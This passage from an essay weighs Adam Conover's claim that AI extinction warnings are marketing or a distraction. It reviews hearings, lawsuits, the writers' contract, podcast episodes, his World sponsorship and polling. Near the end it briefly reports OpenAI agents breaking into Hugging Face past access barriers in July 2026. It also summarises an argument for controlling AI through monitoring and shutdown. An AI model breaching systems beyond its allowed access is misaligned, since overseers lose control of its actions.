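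One result fits Conover's argument. In the second study, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though after correction this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hoes and Gilardi tested for the effect again in the third study, with 4,800 people, and found no significant effect. Participants in that study also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

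This is good evidence against the idea that a scary story makes a reader forget about bias or lost jobs. But reading five headlines in one sitting only weakly approximates months of news coverage. More importantly, a reader can rate two dangers highly, while newspapers have limited front-page space and committees can hold only so many hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says in its review of the research that the study counts against distraction in individuals but does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

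Altman's first hearing offers a small example of what legislators pay attention to. Blumenthal read aloud Altman's old line about superhuman machine intelligence threatening humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", and Altman answered about jobs. Marcus pointed out that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear. When Altman did, he spoke only of "significant harm to the world".

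The senators asked mostly about elections, privacy, children, local news and copyright. Senator Marsha Blackburn asked Altman to promise not to train AI on musicians' copyrighted work without their consent. He said creators should benefit from the technology, but he didn't make the promise. Near the end, Marcus said they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk", and Altman agreed that they had spent most of the time on current risks and said that was appropriate. At this hearing, a famous warning about extinction led to a discussion of present harms, but one hearing doesn't show how every government responded. The British government's AI Safety Summit that November followed discussions of existential risk in Downing Street and the White House.

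### The writers' contract and two lawsuits

Conover's union, the Writers Guild of America, won limits on studios' use of AI while extinction was in the news. The writers' strike began on 2 May 2023, four weeks before the extinction statement, and the guild reached a deal with the studios on 24 September. Under the new contract, AI could not count as a writer and its output could not count as source material, so a studio couldn't have a chatbot produce a first draft and then pay a writer the lower rate for a rewrite. Studios couldn't require writers to use AI, and had to tell them if any material they were given was AI-generated. The two sides did not settle whether studios could train AI on scripts, and the guild reserved the right to object.

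All of this happened despite a summer of extinction headlines. The writers could stop work, which was more useful to them than press attention. Conover has since made a similar point about politics in general. According to American University's *Apocalyptic Optimist*, he considers viral infographics "garbage" compared with organizing face to face. If he is right, the distraction claim matters less for organized workers than for people who depend on publicity, such as illustrators without a union.

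Copyright owners made progress in court. Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for training its models on their books. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that the training was fair use, which allows some copying without permission, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic agreed that September to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Other courts could still disagree after the settlement about whether training itself is legal.

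Renters in Massachusetts sued SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, in 2022, arguing that its scores discriminated against Black and Hispanic applicants who used housing vouchers. This case also ended in a settlement, for about $2.3 million, which a judge approved in November 2024. SafeRent accepted limits on scoring voucher holders and admitted no wrongdoing.

Both lawsuits used laws that existed before ChatGPT, and judges have to rule on the cases in front of them regardless of what newspapers cover. Distraction would do more damage on subjects where people need a new law, because legislators can ignore them. Musicians' consent, which Blackburn asked about, was one of those subjects.

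## Later episodes, the World sponsorship and the public turn against AI, 2024 to 2026

Conover kept returning to AI on *Factually!* after 2023, and his guests disagreed with one another. Some thought the technology was too weak to justify its cost. Others thought the people building it really believed it might kill everyone, which is hard to reconcile with calling their warnings marketing. The written record of these episodes consists mostly of unsigned show notes, which summarize the guest's thesis but give only hints of Conover's opinion.

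### The 2024 episodes on the bubble and on hype

In 2024 Conover interviewed Ed Zitron, a technology critic who thinks the AI industry is a financial bubble. According to the notes for the Factually! episode, *The A.I. Bubble is Bursting with Ed Zitron*, ChatGPT was burning "obscene amounts of cash daily with little return", Google's AI was giving useless and sometimes dangerous advice, and tech companies would soon run out of new training data. One question in the notes is what happens to an industry that has bet tens of billions of dollars on AI if AI is really this costly and limited.

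In his 2023 video, Conover said companies sold shareholders on a product's potential. Zitron adds that the potential has to become profit at some point. His timing was off. The episode's title describes the bubble as already bursting, but Anthropic had reached a trillion-dollar valuation by May 2026, as Cal Newport said on his podcast Deep Questions in *Is the AI Doom Fever Breaking?* (2026). Zitron could reply that a bubble looks like that just before it bursts. The worry about training data has held up less well, because the models have improved enormously since then. In any case, a crash would be weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Investors lost fortunes on internet companies in 2000, but the internet still went on to change most industries.

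In October 2024 Conover talked to Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral student there, about their book *AI Snake Oil*. According to the notes for the Factually! episode, *Two Computer Scientists Debunk A.I. Hype with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor*, the hype comes from "how it's marketed" and not from what AI can do. They discussed products that are labeled "AI" but don't use any, and others in which low-paid people do the work out of sight.

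Those cases are good support for Conover's complaint about "the marketing term AI". But a company that passes off human workers as software wants its customers to think the software works, and it gains nothing from telling them the software might kill them.

### Karen Hao and the sincerity of the lab leaders

In May 2025 Conover spoke to the journalist Karen Hao, whose book *Empire of AI* was about to come out, about AI companies as a religion. Zitron also interviewed her, in the Better Offline episode *Empires of AI With Karen Hao*, and described the book as the story of OpenAI and the arms race around large language models.

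Hao's earlier reporting gives an example of the religion. In 2023 she and Charlie Warzel wrote in *The Atlantic* that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had commissioned a wooden effigy of an AI that does not do what humans want, and burned it at an off-site meeting of the company's leaders. He may have been performing for his colleagues, but no customers or investors were there to impress, and this would be strange behavior for someone who saw the danger only as marketing.

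According to Newport, such beliefs began in the 2000s with rationalism, a movement popular among engineers around San Francisco. Its members tried to correct biases in human thinking, including the habit of ignoring very unlikely events. Some rationalists proposed to weigh a danger by multiplying its probability by the harm it would do. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people would then count the same as a one-in-ten chance of killing 80,000, because each has an expected toll of 8,000 deaths. On this reasoning, an asteroid may deserve as much attention as a hurricane. The people who studied such dangers settled on asteroids, pandemics and superintelligent AI as the three to worry about.

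That calculation doesn't require superintelligence to be likely or near. Newport thinks ChatGPT changed this, because a program that converses fluently seems to have a mind. People who had spent years listing the ways superintelligence might arrive now thought it was arriving, and that they would be the heroes who had warned everyone. OpenAI had started as a nonprofit inside this subculture, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they wanted more attention to the risk. Newport says that when Altman and Amodei frightened the public, they were talking the way everyone they knew talked, and he doesn't think "they were playing 4D chess."

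Newport offers this only as his own theory, and he still thinks the usual explanation, that frightening talk attracts investment, is partly true. His account of the psychology is guesswork, but it is supported by the fact that the worry about superintelligence is older than the companies.

Better evidence came on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, announced that he was resigning because OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, points out that he had reportedly worked at Anthropic for about six weeks, or a few months at most. That is a reason to doubt how much he had seen, but not his sincerity.

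The replies from people who still worked at Anthropic were more surprising. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade and said the company did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence safe. His colleague Samuel Marks added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport (2026) quotes both and calls the statements stunning.

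These posts are hard to read as a sales campaign. Few companies would choose to tell the public, in the months before a possible stock market listing, that they have no plan for preventing their product from killing everyone. Marks's remark is also evidence against the idea that frightened engineers are working for cynical executives, although he is describing his bosses' beliefs from the outside.

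An obvious objection is that people who believed these warnings would stop building AI. *Is Sam Altman Playing Us?*, in rocanews, sets Altman's 2015 warning about superhuman machine intelligence beside his apparent determination to build it, including a reported attempt to raise more than $5 trillion for chips. But someone who believes that a rival will build dangerous AI anyway may want to build it first and more carefully. That reasoning may be wrong, and it is convenient for a person who also wants to be rich or famous, but people can hold it sincerely. It also explains the behavior at least as well as secret disbelief in the danger does.

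In 2023 Emily Bender, whose work shaped Conover's early view, described apocalyptic visions of AI as marketing, but even she accepts that some people in the industry sincerely believe in them. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, write that a subculture in the industry "fervently believes they are building a machine god, possibly a malevolent one". They also call the story of an AI apocalypse "ultimately the narrative of Big Tech". The two statements are compatible because, in their view, doomers and enthusiasts share the belief that powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable, and that belief helps the industry whoever expresses it. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, likewise suggests that the warnings can double as a pitch for AI's extraordinary power.

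The inflation claim can hold even if lab leaders are sincere, but only as a claim about the effects of their warnings. On intentions, Hao's description of the companies as a religion is closer to an alternative to Conover's view than to an argument for it. Lab leaders may profit from their warnings, but a critic who says they invented the danger to make money needs some evidence that they don't believe in it.

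### The World sponsorship

In the same month as the Hao interview, Conover damaged his standing as a critic of Altman by posting a paid video promoting World, a project Altman co-founded, formerly called Worldcoin. World offers people a way to prove online that they are human. A device called the Orb scans their eyes, and in return they get an entry in an identity database and about fifty dollars in cryptocurrency. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman’s eye-scanning orb startup says employees should only care about work*, reports that Alex Blania, who runs the company behind the Orb, thinks its mission is so important that employees should care about nothing else.

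World had just fully launched in the United States. Garbage Day's *Sam Altman wants your eyeballs* (2025) summed up the business as "they make you sick to sell you the cure". One of Altman's companies fills the internet with machine-made text, and another charges for proof that a person is not a machine. This is a much clearer example of fear selling a product than anything in the debate about extinction, because people who worry about bots have a direct reason to want an Orb, while fear of the end of the world gives no such reason to buy a ChatGPT subscription.

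Garbage Day thought World had duped Conover, and called the promotion an embarrassing misfire for someone who had spent years attacking this sort of thing. Rebecca Watson, who writes about science and skepticism at Skepchick, was harsher. She published "Adam Conover Ruins His Own Reputation" on 13 May 2025 and also made a video about the sponsorship. Conover deleted his promotion.

He then released an apology titled "Why I Became a Crypto Shill". According to The A.V. Club's *Adam Conover apologizes for becoming a "crypto shill"*, he said he was "humiliated", thanked the people who had yelled at him and announced that he would not take World's money. He spent several minutes saying that he didn't really know why he had done it. He suggested that he may have thought he was smarter than World and could quietly mock the company while it paid him. In the surviving clips, he keeps urging viewers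 to make up their own minds, which lends this explanation some support.

Most of the apology is an attack on the Orb in the style of *Adam Ruins Everything*. Conover used the same *MIT Technology Review* reporting that his critics had used against him. It described how the company trained the device on villagers in poor communities, who received tiny sums for having their eyes scanned. He also argued that World has to pay people to look into the Orb because it has no real use, and called it "the creepiest tech product Silicon Valley has ever produced".

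The sponsorship is a fair reason to trust Conover less when his audience has to take his word for something, such as whether a product he recommends is any good. He had a reputation for checking claims, and he used it to promote a company whose record he could have looked up beforehand. But his case against AI companies rests on evidence that other people can check, including misleading product videos, what companies tell investors and how they lobby, and the sponsorship didn't change that evidence. If anything, his motives for criticizing Altman are a little clearer afterwards, because he would have profited more by keeping quiet and keeping the money.

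In his apology, Conover could not say with confidence why he had made a two-faced advertisement, even after weeks of criticism had forced him to think about it. Yet his claim that AI executives talk about catastrophe to distract people requires him to be confident about the motives of people he knows far less well than himself.

### Steven Adler on AI's dangers

In a December 2025 episode of Factually!, Conover interviewed Steven Adler, who takes the dangers of AI seriously. Adler led product safety at OpenAI, left in late 2024, and wrote on X in January 2025 that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development". The notes for the episode, *An AI Safety Expert Explains the Dangers of AI with Steven Adler*, begin with the wrongful-death lawsuits against companies like OpenAI over users who killed themselves. They then cover risks to society, "the unknown risks", and the question of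 whether AI can ever really be safe.

The notes include the question of why anyone should assume that AI is safe, which people worried about extinction also ask, and they don't describe Adler's worry as a sales technique. The conversation is also hard to reconcile with the distraction claim, since Adler came on as a safety researcher and the notes begin with harm that had already happened. Someone who thinks that companies release products before they understand them has a reason to worry about both today's chatbots and much stronger systems later.

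Conover could fairly answer that the lawsuits support what he has said since 2023, because a chatbot does not have to be superintelligent to hurt someone. But the products in those cases are dangerous partly because they work well enough for people to confide in them, which is a different complaint from calling them barely functional.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to Factually! in March 2026 for the episode *Debunking AI’s “Existential Risk” with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor*. They discussed their essay "AI as Normal Technology", which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University had published in April 2025. The essay argues in detail that superintelligence is the wrong thing to fear, without relying on a theory about anyone's motives. Conover's side had mostly lacked an argument of this kind.

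The two count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, even though both transformed the economy. They first distinguish inventing new AI methods from building useful products, and both of these from adoption. Methods can improve in months, but hospitals, banks and courts change over years, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. Similarly, factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, once they had rearranged the whole factory to take advantage of electricity.

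Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument against superintelligence on a distinction between intelligence and power, which they define as the ability to change the world. People today have far more power than their ancestors did, with much the same brains, because they have better tools and institutions. AI is one of those tools, so they argue that an AI system should be compared with people who use AI. The gap between those two is much smaller than the gap between humans and other animals. They also argue that performance on some important tasks has a ceiling. Political events depend so much on chance that even a superb forecaster may do only slightly better than a good team of people, and there are limits to how far anyone can persuade people to act against their own interests.

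According to the essay, an AI system could gain power only if people handed it over, and they have many ways to hold some back. They can restrict what a system has access to, monitor it, audit it and build in ways to shut it off. A company would be foolish to put an AI in charge of something vital before it had proved reliable in smaller jobs. On this view, safety is a continuing task, like keeping a computer network secure, and does not depend on getting an AI's goals exactly right at the first attempt.

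The argument that slow adoption in places like hospitals protects us looks weak if the fastest adopters are the AI labs themselves, because a lab that uses AI to build better AI doesn't have to wait for anyone else to reorganize. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) dismisses such self-improvement as a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s. That dismissal also looks weak, because an old idea can still come true, and the models' progress on research tasks makes this one harder to dismiss than it was when the essay came out.

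The essay's other weak point is its argument about control. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they got past the kind of barrier the essay relies on. Its defenders can say, perhaps rightly, that those barriers were badly built and better ones would have held. But that defense depends on companies building good barriers while they race one another, and Conover has never been inclined to trust them to do that.

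The word "debunking" in the episode's title is too strong. The show notes' description of the essay as an "alternative vision" is more accurate, because the essay sets one forecast against another. Narayanan had already discussed the same disagreement in Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024) with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who fears an AI catastrophe. The hosts wanted the two men to find common ground, which would have been pointless if either had been advertising something.

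### The June 2026 monologue and the public's opinion of AI

On 4 June 2026 Conover released a YouTube monologue called "Welp, everyone HATES A.I." His podcast, *Factually!*, carried what appears to be the same monologue in audio form, titled "Here's Proof EVERYONE hates A.I." According to the episode notes, tech CEOs are the last holdouts, and even they are starting to admit that everyone hates AI.

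Conover's "everyone" was an exaggeration, but opinion in the United States had turned in the direction he described. Newport reported on Deep Questions that a clear majority of Americans in a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll thought AI would do more harm than good. He said the numbers had been the other way round a year earlier.

Some executives had already changed their tone. In July 2025 Altman was still calling AI "this weird emergent thing" and saying that "no one knows what happens next" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*). By the spring of 2026 he was tweeting that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", and that "jobs doomerism is likely long-term wrong". Around the same time, Jensen Huang of Nvidia said it was "ridiculous" to scare people with talk of an existential threat or of AI eliminating half of entry-level jobs.

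Newport took these remarks as a sign that the industry was backing away from warnings of doom. He suggested that bankers preparing Anthropic and OpenAI to go public had told them to stop terrifying people, that the companies had noticed the polls, and that reporters had become less credulous. The evidence for a general retreat is weak. Huang had never been a doomer, so his remarks were not a change of heart, and Altman's tweet was about jobs, not extinction. Newport himself was complaining again within weeks. In June he published *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, prompted partly by an Anthropic report on AI that builds AI, and he repeated the charge in an interview for Amanpour and Company's *Doom Trolling* (2026). Hubinger and Marks posted their warnings three months after that.

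If the warnings were marketing, they seem to have been bad marketing, at least with the public. The inflation claim holds only if people who hear a warning want the powerful thing it describes. Voters who expect AI to do more harm than good are more likely to support strict rules and oppose new data centers than to admire the company that frightened them.

The poll doesn't show that the warnings caused the hostility. People also worry about their jobs, and they have seen the lawsuits and the flood of machine-made text that Conover complains about. Some of them may dislike AI for the reasons he gives.

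A defender of the inflation claim can also say that the warnings were always meant for investors rather than the public. Newport points to Anthropic's claims about Mythos, the model it withheld in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities. The company presented Mythos as a threat to everyone's computer security, and soon afterwards reached its trillion-dollar valuation. Newport thinks the frightening presentation made a big difference. It may have, but investors would also have paid for the hacking ability itself, however the company described it.

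The same words can therefore raise a company's price among investors and lower its reputation among everybody else. This would support part of the inflation claim, but only in a narrower form than the claim that fear sells AI. It would also give companies a reason to speak differently to different audiences, or to say less when they need the goodwill of ordinary shareholders. If Altman still believes what he wrote in 2015, a reassuring tone before a stock market listing deserves at least as much suspicion as the warnings did.
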